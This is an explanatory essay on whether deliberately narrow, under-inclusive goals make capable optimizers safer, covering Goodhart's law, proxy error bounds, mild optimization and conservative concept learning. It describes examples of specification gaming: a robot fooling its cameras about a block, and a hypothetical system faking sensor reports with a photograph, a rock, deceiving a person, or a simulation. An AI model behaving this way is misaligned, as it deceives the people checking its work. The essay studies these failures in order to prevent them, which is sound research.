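# Under-inclusive goals: whether a deliberately narrow goal makes a capable optimizer safer

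## What it means to specify a goal too narrowly on purpose

An under-inclusive goal for an AI system excludes many results its designer would have been happy with in order to exclude all those the designer would regret. Designers consider such goals because they can rarely write down exactly what they want. For example, they couldn't list every object that would work as a screwdriver, but they could easily identify many ordinary ones. A goal that accepts only ordinary screwdrivers rejects clever new designs along with useless ones, but it may keep a very capable system from producing results that satisfy the wording of a request and defeat its purpose.

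The idea took shape in 2015 and 2016 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. Researchers there had become interested in systems that carry out limited tasks for a user rather than pursue open-ended plans of their own. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, used the example of painting all the cars on Earth pink. The difficulty is getting a powerful system to simply paint the cars. It might instead paint everything pink to avoid missing anything that could count as a car, or use white paint under pink light because white paint is cheaper.

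An outcome is a way the world could be once the system has done its work. The acceptable set contains every outcome the designer would accept, whether or not anyone can describe it. The specified set contains every outcome that counts as success under the goal the system receives. With a perfect specification the two sets would be identical, but in practice there are false positives, false negatives, or both. A false positive is an unacceptable outcome that counts as success. If the goal is to make cars pink, one example is a world where every car is pink and so is every dog. A false negative is an acceptable outcome that does not count as success, such as a fleet of cars in a nice pink just outside the range the designer wrote down.

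"All cars are pink" is an over-inclusive goal, because a world where the dogs are pink too satisfies it. An under-inclusive goal would be closer to "ordinary cars have an ordinary coat of one named paint, and their surroundings are unchanged." This excludes many acceptable outcomes, but the designer accepts any number of these false negatives and aims for no false positives, which are unacceptable outcomes that satisfy the goal. A careless goal can easily have both kinds of error, so excluding many acceptable outcomes does not by itself make a goal under-inclusive.

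Most systems work with a score rather than a list of successes. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimizes in place of what the designer values. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write G(s) for the true value of a state of the world s and M(s) for its proxy score, and consider a rule that permits every state whose score is at least some threshold c. The specified set is then all states with M(s) ≥ c. A maximizer picks the option with the highest proxy score among all it can reach.

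### Goodhart's law

Proxies that work well in ordinary use often stop working once somebody optimizes them. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). The best-known version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Curse*, an essay on the same problem in AI, gives the example of IBM, which once paid its programmers by the line of code. Under such a scheme, lines of code track real productivity even less well than before.

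Goodhart's law covers several different failures. A proxy may be noisy, so that choosing the top scorer partly means choosing luck. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. A proxy may also correlate with the goal without causing it, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain. Or other people may game the measure. The failure most relevant to under-inclusive goals is extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy that tracks value on ordinary outcomes stops doing so on extreme ones.

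Manheim and Garrabrant trace extremal Goodhart to two causes. The first is an overly simple model: a curve fitted to ordinary cases may leave out terms that are tiny in the observed range but can dominate once selection moves far outside it. The second is a change of regime, where the relationship itself differs in the extreme region. In their example, an instrument reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so someone could learn the relation between measured wind speed and damage perfectly for moderate winds and still be wrong about storms.

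Demski and Garrabrant stress that this failure can be invisible under weak optimization of the proxy and then appear abruptly. It is not inevitable, though. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result depends on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Long tails make it more likely that optimizing the proxy is actively harmful.

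Even if a goal misjudges very few outcomes, a maximizer may pick one of them every time. Suppose a system can reach a million outcomes, and the goal rates ten of them far too high. A system that picked outcomes at random would pick one of those ten once in 100,000 tries on average. A maximizer picks the outcome with the highest rating, so if that outcome is one of the ten, it makes the error on every try.

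The ten errors tend to gather near the top of the ranking because they are overestimates, which score higher than they deserve, though none is guaranteed to rank first. If they were scattered through the ranking by chance, the maximizer would be exactly as safe as the random picker. The central claim of *Goodhart's Curse* is that optimizing a proxy powerfully amounts to searching for the places where the proxy exceeds the true value. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who takes an apple at random will very probably be fine, but someone who optimizes as hard as possible may end up choosing only among bad apples.

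A more capable system is also more likely to be able to reach one of the errors. If a system can reach only a random thousand of the million outcomes, the chance that any of the ten errors is among them is about 1 percent. The chance rises to about 65 percent if it can reach 100,000 outcomes, and to 100 percent if it can reach the full million. The same goal can therefore pass its tests on a weak system and fail on a strong one.

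Narrowing a goal by raising the score required for success can make it much more dangerous. Suppose the ten misjudged outcomes have the ten highest scores. If the goal counts the top 1,000 outcomes as successes, one success in a hundred is a false positive. If it counts only the top 100, one in ten is, and if it counts only the top ten, all of them are. So the designer has to narrow the goal toward the clear and typical cases, which usually means away from the highest scores, rather than just make the specified set smaller.

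### The argument for under-inclusion

The argument for a deliberately narrow goal is that if every outcome in the specified set is acceptable, and the system brings about one of them, the result is acceptable. The designer does not need to know exactly where the boundary of acceptable outcomes lies, as long as the specified set stays well inside it. The argument applies however powerful the system is, because the set contains no unacceptable outcomes for a maximizer to find.

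A deliberately narrow goal excludes good outcomes as well as bad ones. Suppose 200,000 of the million outcomes are acceptable and the goal admits only 5,000, all of them acceptable. The designer rules out every bad outcome but also gives up 195,000 good ones, quite possibly including the best. That seems worthwhile for many tasks, but less so in a competitive setting. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who commented on Yudkowsky's page, objected that a system restricted in this way remains at a significant disadvantage relative to an unrestricted one. If so, a designer who narrows the goal may lose out to one who does not.

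The short version hides a good deal. Written out more carefully, the argument is:

1. Every outcome in the specified set that the system can reach is acceptable, including outcomes unlike any example the designer looked at.
2. The description of an outcome covers everything the designer cares about.
3. The system can reach an outcome in the specified set, and does.
4. The way it gets there does no harm of its own.
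5. Therefore the result is acceptable.

The conclusion follows, so any trouble must lie in the premises, and each of them is open to doubt.

A designer checks a goal against examples, but the system acts on everything within its reach. *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, an early post on the problem, warns that a concept learned from human judgements may depart from those judgements in any number of edge cases outside the domain of the training data. Christiano described a modest real example that he had heard from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team demonstrated a task to a robot (putting a block into a slot, as he remembered it), trained the robot to recognise success, and then trained it to produce what it would recognise as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where the block looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot. He thought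 the team had fixed this by adding information about the position of the robot's joints, which was an easy repair because people could see the error. The inclusion premise requires that no such error remain, and removing most of them does little good if one that is left scores highest.

A goal can also specify some things very narrowly and leave the rest open. For example, a designer may fix a paint's shade of pink to four decimal places but leave open whether the paint is poisonous. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, optimization will often push the others to extreme values.

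Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines a theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about one precise version of an under-inclusive goal. Suppose resources are limited, providing any feature of the world uses some of them, and the proxy score always rises with more of each feature it includes. Then maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because as long as any resources are still going to an omitted feature, the system can raise its score by shifting some of them to an included one.

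Whether that is bad depends on the case. In Neth's toy example, value is happiness x plus beauty y, and the budget allows any combination with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best affordable world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of about 6.64. A system that maximizes only happiness produces about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world began with 3 of each, total value falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it began with 2 of each, total value rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, despite the loss of beauty. Neth therefore proposes a further condition for real harm: some neglected feature is currently above its minimum, and every feasible world where it is at its minimum is worse than the current one. This condition seems to hold for most things people care about but forget to mention.

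The theorem does not directly apply to a goal that a fixed number of pink cars would fully satisfy, because such a goal does not reward more of anything. The goal gives the system no reason to reduce the neglected features as far as possible, but no reason to protect them either. If sacrificing them makes success even slightly more certain, a system that maximizes its chance of success will sacrifice them.

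A goal narrow enough to satisfy the inclusion premise may be impossible to reach. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 scanned examples. The narrowest possible concept admits exactly those 10,000 objects, and since the system cannot copy any of them to the precision of the scan, it cannot make anything that counts as a screwdriver. Each narrowing that removes possible false positives also risks removing the outcomes the system could have produced.

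Finally, a system can reach an acceptable end state by unacceptable means. The cars may all end up the right pink, in an otherwise ordinary world, after the system has run over several people to reach them. A designer could define outcomes to include everything that happens along the way, which would make the fourth premise part of the first. But specifying acceptable histories of the world is a much larger task than specifying acceptable cars.

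### Narrowing the target and limiting the search

So far, narrowness has meant restricting what counts as success. A designer can instead restrict how hard the system searches, which is called mild optimization. The system pursues a goal well enough without searching for the best possible way to meet it. Taylor and colleagues list the two approaches as separate research problems, alongside a third, penalising a system for large side effects.

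A limited target does not necessarily limit the effort a system puts into reaching it, though the two are easy to confuse. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system instructed to make only 1,000 paperclips. It might use every resource at its disposal to make sure that it had made 1,000 and that its sensors had not miscounted.

The two approaches also rest on different assumptions. Narrowing the target works only if it removes every false positive the system can reach. If it does, and the other premises hold, the strength of the search no longer matters. Limiting the search can work even if some false positives remain, as long as they are rare among the options the system chooses from. In the example with ten errors among the top 1,000, a maximizer may pick an error every time, while a system that picks at random from the 1,000 will pick one about once in a hundred tries. Taylor's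 quantilizer, proposed in 2015, builds on this second idea by sampling at random from the better part of a trusted range of actions.

*Goodhart's Curse* presents both restrictions as responses to strong optimization, but argues that each is vulnerable to the same problem. If the definition of "mild" has a gap that permits a lot of optimization, or the "conservative" boundary is slightly misplaced, a strong optimizer will tend to end up in the flaw. Using both restrictions together still helps. Suppose narrowing the goal removes nine of the ten errors and leaves one among the 1,000 options that still count as successes. A maximizer may still choose that error, but a random pick among the 1,000 will miss it 999 times out of 1,000.

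## How small errors in a goal become large under strong optimization

A maximizer can do well with a proxy that is slightly wrong about every outcome, but terribly with one that is exactly right about all but one outcome in a million. Limiting the error at each outcome the system can reach protects the designer, while a low average error gives almost no protection.

### A limit on every error

Write G(s), as before, for the true value of an outcome s, and M(s) for its proxy score. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε on any outcome within reach. Let s* be the outcome with the highest true value, and ŝ the outcome with the highest proxy score, which is the one a maximizer picks. Then:

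1. G(ŝ) ≥ M(ŝ) − ε, because the proxy overrates ŝ by at most ε.
2. M(ŝ) ≥ M(s*), because ŝ has the highest score.
3. M(s*) ≥ G(s*) − ε, because the proxy underrates s* by at most ε.
4. Therefore G(ŝ) ≥ G(s*) − 2ε.

A system that maximizes a proxy ends up with an outcome that is worse than the best one it could reach by at most twice the proxy's largest error. If the proxy is never off by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is at most 0.1, however many outcomes the system can reach.

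*Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* (Alizadeh, Bhargava and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version for policies that a company learns from its logs, such as rules for recommending films. The loss is at most the error on the best option plus the error on the option the maximizer picks. If the proxy badly overrates even one option, the second error, and so the loss, can be arbitrarily large.

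If the designer knows only that the average error over N outcomes is δ, the total error is Nδ, and all of it may fall on a single outcome. The bound on the loss is then Nδ, which grows with the number of outcomes. In a world of a million outcomes worth between 0 and 1, an average error of one millionth gives a bound of 1, which is useless because no loss can exceed 1 anyway. For example, suppose the best outcome is worth 0.9 and the proxy is right about every outcome except a worthless one, which it scores at 1. The average error is one millionth, but the maximizer picks the worthless outcome and loses 0.9.

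Tests of a proxy usually report an average, such as a correlation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate how selectively one can safely use a proxy whose correlation with true value is ρ. If very large errors are common enough that the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, selecting a smaller fraction of the candidates than √(ρ⁻² − 1) can be counterproductive. That limit is roughly the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 percent for a correlation of 0.99. Selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

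Normally distributed errors do far less harm. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough formula for that case, a proxy with the same correlation of 0.99 remains useful for picking out the top one in 50 billion. A designer who knows only the correlation can't tell which kind of error the proxy has, and a test on ordinary outcomes is unlikely to reveal the rare, large errors that distinguish the two.

### One wrong score

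*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how accurate a test must be to exclude the worst proxies. In its scenario, researchers train a system until its values agree closely enough with human values, and then deploy it. The paper defines an optimizer as any process that starts with a probability distribution over all states of the world and shifts probability toward states with high proxy scores. As the optimizer's power grows without limit, all the probability ends up on the states with the highest scores.

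A proxy can be defined as catastrophic in a given world if unlimited optimization power drives true value down to the lowest level possible there. This must happen for every starting distribution and every optimizer, so a proxy that ruins the world under some optimizers and improves it under others does not qualify.

The simplest version of the model has finitely many states, with values between 0 and 1. The researchers can guarantee that the proxy differs from true value on at most a fraction β of the states. Suppose no state has a true value of 1 and some states are better than others. Then a catastrophic proxy can satisfy this guarantee exactly when β is at least 1/N, where N is the number of states, which means the proxy is allowed to be wrong on at least one state.

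The proof has two cases. If the test allows no mistakes, the only proxy that passes is true value itself, which is not catastrophic. If the test allows one mistake, a proxy can pass by matching the true values everywhere except at the worst state, which it scores 1. That state alone has the highest score, so every optimizer ends up there.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a system that controls two switches at a railway junction. Two trains are approaching. People prefer both to go straight, because an unnecessary turn causes a delay. If both trains turn, they crash.

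| Switch setting | True value | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the junction's four settings, but a maximizer picks the fourth and crashes the trains. That error rate is high, though the same mistake would look negligible at a larger junction. Twenty switches have over a million combined settings, so a proxy that is wrong only about the worst one would pass a test that tolerates one error in a million.

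The requirement is looser if people regard some states as perfect. As long as true value takes at least three levels, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other state. Any perfect state that kept its score of 1 would tie for the top of the ranking, and an optimizer might choose it. With 1,000 perfect states among a million, a catastrophic proxy needs at least 1,001 errors instead of one.

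This is mildly encouraging for limited tasks, where many different outcomes might fully satisfy the designer. But part of the improvement comes from how "catastrophic" is defined. If the crash and a thousand perfect states all score 1, the proxy doesn't count as catastrophic, even though a system that breaks the tie in favor of the crash will still crash the trains.

Cross and colleagues prove that no test of this kind is strict enough for worlds that vary continuously. A catastrophic proxy can pass even if the researchers tolerate only tiny differences between proxy and true value, and allow larger ones only in a tiny share of cases. The proxy may follow true value almost everywhere and have one very thin spike at the worst point.

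Cross and colleagues' results rule out a guarantee based on the rate of agreement alone, but they don't show that trained systems will have proxies like the spiked one. Cross and colleagues say that this proxy is not particularly natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strong test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible proxy, which their model leaves out.

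They also consider a proxy that includes everything that matters but gives some things the wrong weight. The goal of a restaurant's purchasing system may include both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet the system may still sacrifice satisfaction completely because the goal gives meals too much weight. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty from the previous section, with the same budget, a proxy that gives beauty a twentieth of the total weight or less produces no beauty at all, just like a proxy that omits it.

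### Errors in one direction

All these disasters happen only when the proxy overrates some outcome. If the proxy M never exceeds the true value G, so that M(s) ≤ G(s) for every reachable outcome s, then the outcome ŝ that the maximizer picks satisfies G(ŝ) ≥ M(ŝ). Its true value is therefore at least the highest proxy score, which the designer can see.

Since M(ŝ) ≥ M(s*), the loss compared with the best outcome is also limited to at most G(s*) − M(s*), the amount by which the proxy underrates the best outcome. Errors on other outcomes don't affect this limit, however large or numerous they are.

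In the railway example, a cautious proxy might score the four settings, in the order of the table, at 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.0. It is wrong about three settings, while the catastrophic proxy was wrong about one, but the average error is 0.25 for both. Because the cautious proxy never overrates a setting, the one it scores highest, at 0.5, must have a true value of at least 0.5. A maximizer turns train 2 and gets a true value of 0.7. It misses the best setting, which the proxy badly underrates, but nobody is hurt.

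A proxy that never overrates a setting guarantees only that the chosen setting's true value is at least the highest proxy score. If the proxy gives all four settings a score of 0, the guaranteed value is only 0, and the crash meets that too. The settings tie, so the system could choose to crash the trains. A cautious proxy is useful only if it still gives a high score to something the system can do.

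The proxy can overrate an outcome without doing harm as long as another outcome scores higher. If the crash scored 0.49 on the cautious proxy, the maximizer would still turn train 2, but at 0.51 it would crash the trains. If the proxy never overrates any outcome by more than e, the true value of the outcome the maximizer chooses is at least the top proxy score minus e. Here too the designer needs a limit on the proxy's error that holds for every outcome, but it only has to cover overestimates.

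An under-inclusive goal is the simplest case of a one-sided proxy. Suppose acceptable outcomes are worth 1 and all others 0, and the goal scores successes 1 and everything else 0. The score never exceeds the true value if and only if the goal counts no unacceptable outcome as a success. The earlier goal, which admitted 5,000 of 200,000 acceptable outcomes, meets this condition even though it is wrong about 19.5 percent of the million outcomes. That guarantee is empty only if the system can reach none of the 5,000.

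Statisticians have used the same reasoning, which they call pessimism, to choose policies from limited data. They subtract a margin for uncertainty from each option's estimated value and pick the option with the highest result. Alizadeh and colleagues show that the chosen option is then worse than the best one by at most twice the best option's margin. The factor of two arises because the best option's estimate may already be too low by the full margin before anyone subtracts it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a simple choice among options with random rewards, where the past data need to cover the best option well but may cover the others badly.

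The hard part is making sure the scores really are underestimates. Ishikawa and Tamano (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, study rules that assign treatments to patients when the recorded benefit may be too optimistic. They assume that somebody can supply, for each case, an allowance large enough that the recorded benefit minus the allowance never exceeds the true benefit. The true value of any treatment rule is then at least its certified value, but this result depends heavily on the assumption. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) similarly requires the error margins to hold for all the candidate policies at once. A single margin that is too small, on an option that looks very good, is enough to lose the guarantee.

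### How much a designer would have to specify

A designer could try to avoid these errors by putting more information into the goal. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a lower bound on how much information this requires. In their model, the designer sends the system a certain number of bits about what she values before it learns about its environment. The system turns these bits into a proxy that scores outcomes, learns exactly how its environment works, and does whatever maximizes the expected score.

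The result is measured against two baselines. The first is a policy chosen without any information, which is useless but fairly harmless. For example, a robot with a randomly initialized network falls over and lies there. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random function of its camera images. It is far more dangerous, because it is good at rearranging the world and has no reason to leave anything in place. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below some threshold between these two baselines.

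Let v be that threshold, and let b be a level slightly above what a capable system achieves by optimizing an uninformed goal (the mean of its true value plus half the standard deviation). The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which a system that knows its environment could bring that outcome about, averaged over the environments it might face. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. To stay at or above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

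(1/p) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about the designer's values. The expression in square brackets is a KL divergence, here a measure of how far apart the levels v and b are. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

The factor 1/p arises because the system may be unable to reach a particular safe outcome. The designer therefore needs, in effect, a list of safe outcomes for the system to try in order until it finds one it can reach. If each is reachable with probability p, the system will have to try 1/p of them on average.

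How large is the bound? Take a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.001 and an attainability of one in a million. The expression in brackets comes to about 4 bits, so the designer must convey about 4 million bits. That is half a megabyte, about as much as the plain text of a novel. It is a lot to write by hand, but it is hardly prohibitive for someone who trains a reward model on human judgements. (Nor is it sufficient. The theorem gives a minimum, and half a megabyte of the wrong information would not help.)

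The result therefore matters only if safe outcomes are far rarer or far harder to reach than this. The bound grows only logarithmically with rarity, so lowering the baseline from one in a thousand to one in a trillion raises it from about 4 million bits to about 19 million. Lowering attainability from one in a million to one in a trillion raises the bound a millionfold, from about 4 million bits to about 500 gigabytes.

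Marklund and colleagues believe that realistic numbers are much larger. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, where an outcome is the entire future stream of requests, data and logs. Describing one such outcome might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. But picking out a safe outcome can take far less information than describing it in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough to identify one, however long its full description. The designer would need to supply terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

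The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the system can't infer anything about one outcome's value from another's. This assumption is too strong, because someone who approves of a pink car today would almost certainly approve of the same car in the same street one second later. Marklund and colleagues relax it by dividing outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The same bound then holds, with the attainability of a whole group replacing that of a single outcome.

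Whether this makes the designer's task much easier depends on how reachability varies within a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that similar outcomes should be about equally reachable. In the extreme case, the system can reach either all of a group or none of it, so grouping changes nothing. If instead a group contains 10,000 outcomes, each independently reachable with a probability of one in a million, then at least one of them is reachable about 1 percent of the time, and the bound falls from 4 million bits to about 400. The truth is presumably between these two cases, but the theorem doesn't show where.

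Whether the system can achieve its goal matters for narrow goals too, as with the concept that admitted only 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. Suppose the designer lists 1,000 acceptable outcomes, and the system has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being able to reach each one. The chance that it can reach at least one is about 0.1 percent. That chance rises to about 63 percent with a million outcomes and to 95 percent with about 3 million.

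A designer can respond by describing broad groups of outcomes ("ordinary cars with an ordinary coat of pink paint") instead of exact ones, which makes success easier to reach but also makes it easier to include mistakes. She can also tell the system to stop if it can't reach anything on the list. The theorem doesn't prove that this rule would be safe or unsafe, because the rule applies to what the system does and the theorem covers only systems that choose by the scores of outcomes.

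### Optimizing a little

The same paper contains a more hopeful theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. The system starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies. It then shifts probability toward policies with higher expected proxy scores, while a penalty keeps it close to where it started. If the starting policies sometimes differ in true value, then however few bits the designer can convey, optimizing some proxy within that limit by some positive amount improves on the starting point.

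The proof uses a proxy that is a scaled-down copy of true value plus independent noise. At the start of optimization, the noise cancels out on average but the signal does not, so true value begins to rise. The gain may be tiny, and the theorem does not provide a way to find the right amount of optimization.

An example shows how wide the range can be between too little optimization and too much. Marklund and colleagues and Cross and colleagues both use a rule that multiplies each option's starting probability by e^(λM), where M is the option's score and λ is the strength of optimization, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The example has about a million outcomes, half worth 0.9 and half worth 0.1, plus one worthless outcome. The proxy scores the worthless outcome at 1 and all the others correctly.

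| Strength λ | Chance of the worthless outcome | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.50 |
| 50 | 1 in 3,400 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 4 percent | 0.86 |
| 150 | 87 percent | 0.12 |
| 200 | 99.9 percent | 0.001 |

Moderate optimization captures nearly all the available value because half a million good outcomes outnumber the single error, but strong optimization of the same proxy loses nearly all of it.

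Not every proxy allows this. At the railway junction, the one error covers a quarter of the world, and the same rule lowers the expected value from the start. The expected value is 0.5 when the switches are set at random, 0.49 at an optimization strength of 1, and 0.26 at a strength of 10.

Neth discusses "chill optimization", in which people stop optimizing a proxy as soon as true value begins to fall, then look for a better one. They must be able to tell whether things are getting better or worse, even if they can't measure true value exactly, and the system must let them switch it off. In the million-outcome world they would also need to act quickly. At a strength of 100, someone watching individual results would still see good outcomes 24 times out of 25. The first clear warning would be the worthless outcome itself, and stopping then would help only if the damage were reversible.

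## Learning a narrow boundary from acceptable examples

A designer who can't define which burritos are acceptable may still have thousands of examples that she was happy with, and a learning algorithm can draw a boundary around them. But it is hard to make that boundary exclude kinds of bad burrito that she has never seen and that aren't in the algorithm's training data.

### Simple and narrow

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on a wiki where Yudkowsky and others wrote about AI alignment, introduces the problem with numbers. Someone has a category in mind. She says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules fit all seven answers:

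| Rule | How many numbers it accepts |
|---|---|
| Odd numbers | Infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

An algorithm that prefers the simplest rule will choose "odd numbers" and so accept −1 and 9^999, which have little in common with the examples except being odd. A rule that accepts only the four examples avoids this, but it rejects every number the person hasn't already named. A conservative concept is a fairly simple rule that accepts as few things as possible, which places it between these two.

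The definition does not specify how much simplicity to give up for narrowness. Moving from odd numbers to primes excludes only 9 and 15, but it introduces the more complex concept of a prime based on four examples. Taylor and colleagues doubt that there is a single natural notion of a conservative concept.

Jessica Taylor's post *Learning a concept using only positive examples* considers settling the trade-off by assuming that the examples are random draws from the category. Four draws produce 3, 5, 13 and 19 in that order with probability 1 in 2,401 if the category is the seven primes from 3 to 19, 1 in 6,561 if it is the nine odd numbers from 3 to 19, and 1 in 6.25 million if it is the fifty odd numbers below 100. The examples are therefore evidence against wide rules, and each further example strengthens that evidence. The bare list of those four numbers gives the highest probability,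 1 in 256, so the algorithm still needs a preference for simplicity. Taylor considers the assumption of random draws too strong, and designers do tend to pick their examples rather than draw them at random.

The burrito problem, also from Arbital, shows why narrowness matters. A designer wants a very capable system to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. Suppose she shows it five acceptable burritos and five other objects, none of which is a poisoned burrito. The simplest rule that separates the two groups then doesn't mention poison. If she adds a burrito laced with botulinum toxin and labels it unacceptable, the system might avoid botulinum but not ricin, and if she adds ricin too, it might still use radioactive iodine. She would have to think of every poison herself. But none of the five acceptable burritos contains ricin, so a rule that stays close to them may exclude ricin even if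 nobody thought of it.

Staying close to the examples is enough only if the system measures closeness by the features that matter. In a comment on *Communicating concepts in value learning*, an essay about teaching goals by example, one reader imagined a system that had seen millions of good burritos and millions of bad ones. A burrito containing one self-replicating nanobot would resemble the good ones more than the bad ones, because it matches the good ones in every other way and no example, good or bad, contained a nanobot, since people can't build them. The essay's author replied that a system could learn for itself which features matter, but had more confidence in one that also saw what happened to people who ate the burritos.

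### Causes rather than observations

Two burritos can look identical to a camera even if one is poisoned. Arbital therefore recommends drawing the boundary around the causes of what the system observes, here the burritos themselves, rather than around the images. A boundary drawn around images allows failures like that of the robot that held a block where it only looked as if it were in the slot.

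Taylor and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a system has to put a sandwich in a room. A camera, a scale and a person with a button report whether it has done so. The system could get the same reports by showing the camera a printed photograph, putting a rock of the right weight on the scale and tricking the person. More sensors would make the reports harder to fake but wouldn't change the system's incentive to fake them.

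They suggest starting from a state of the world that certainly contains a sandwich, describing every state by a short list of features, and scoring each state by how close its features are to those of the known one. The features should help predict what the system would observe after further actions. A photograph of a sandwich and a real sandwich look the same now but would look different if the camera moved, so the features should distinguish them.

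This fails if the system plugs its sensors into a simulation that responds to every action as a room with a sandwich would. Taylor and colleagues propose using features that can't change suddenly. Just before entering the simulation, the system could still find out that there is no sandwich, so that moment should score badly, and the next moment can't score much better. They have not worked this out formally.

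### What the standard learning methods guarantee

The most familiar way to make a classifier cautious is to penalise false positives heavily. If the penalty for a false positive is 100 times the penalty for a false negative, the policy with the lowest expected penalty accepts an object only when the chance that it is acceptable exceeds 100 in 101, or about 99 percent. This guarantees a low average penalty on new cases from the same source as the training examples. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* explains that the guarantee no longer holds when the new cases come from a different distribution. A capable optimizer's products usually come from a different distribution, since it can make things that nobody has made before.

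Choosing the most specific rule that fits the acceptable examples gives a much stronger guarantee. The designer fixes a family of candidate rules, which learning theorists call a hypothesis class. For burritos, each rule might give a range of lengths and a range of weights. The algorithm finds every rule in the family that accepts all the examples, then accepts only the items that all those rules accept. This set of items is called the closure of the examples. If the examples run from 15 to 20 centimeters and from 200 to 400 grams, the closure contains every burrito within both ranges and no others.

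If the true boundary is one of the rules in the family, the closure contains no false positives. The closure contains only objects accepted by every rule that accepts all the examples, and the true rule is one of those rules. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis on this fact. It holds for every object, not just on average, so it applies equally to ordinary objects and to those an optimizer finds by searching for errors.

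If the family is not too rich, enough examples will make the closure's false negatives rare, but only among objects from the same distribution as the examples. This suits an under-inclusive goal because false negatives are merely wasteful, and the closure never makes the dangerous error, a false positive, even on unfamiliar objects.

The closure is also the most a cautious learner can accept. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) point out in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* that a learner can never tell from acceptable examples alone whether anything outside the closure is acceptable.

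All of this depends on the true boundary being in the family. A rule about length and weight can't exclude ricin, so a family of such rules doesn't contain the true boundary for safe burritos, and the closure includes poisoned burritos of ordinary size. A richer family might include the true boundary, but a burrito then has to satisfy more rules, so the closure shrinks. If the family contains every possible rule, the closure is just the list of examples.

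The designer may also want the learned boundary to have the same simple form as the rules in the family, which the closure may lack. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues show that some families can still be learned under this restriction if the learner picks at random among the rules that fit the examples, so that any given point outside the closure has only a small chance of being accepted. This works when cases arrive independently of which rule the learner picked, but an optimizer that knows the rule can deliberately choose its false positives.

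One-class classification drops the assumption about the true boundary. It fits a region around the acceptable examples, such as everything within a certain distance of one of them, and sets the distance so that 99 percent of a fresh batch of acceptable examples fall inside. About 1 percent of later acceptable cases from the same source will then fall outside. This procedure limits only false negatives, the acceptable cases that are wrongly rejected. Doubling the distance would improve the result on the same test but also admit more unacceptable cases, and without unacceptable examples, the data provide no way to tell when the distance is too large.

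A learner can also ask for help. In the "knows what it knows" (KWIK) framework, which Taylor and colleagues discuss, the learner keeps every rule that is still plausible, classifies an object only when all of them agree, and otherwise asks a person. Under certain conditions, it makes no critical errors and asks a limited number of questions, even if new cases differ from old ones. One of the plausible rules must be correct. Efficient versions exist only for simple families of rules.

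The number of questions can also be a problem. If each question can rule out half the remaining rules, 20 questions are enough to find the right one among a million. But if the rules differ only in which poison each one makes an exception for, learning that botulinum is not the exception rules out only one rule, and finding the right one may take close to a million questions.

### Learning what acceptable things are like

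In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Taylor proposes learning a probability distribution instead of a boundary. The system takes files that specify the position of every atom in the example burritos and learns a distribution b from which the examples could plausibly have come. (Taylor assumes unlimited computing power.) It then draws a new burrito at random from b. If b is accurate, this is about as safe as getting one more burrito from the same kitchens. The draw has to be random because the single most probable burrito may be very odd.

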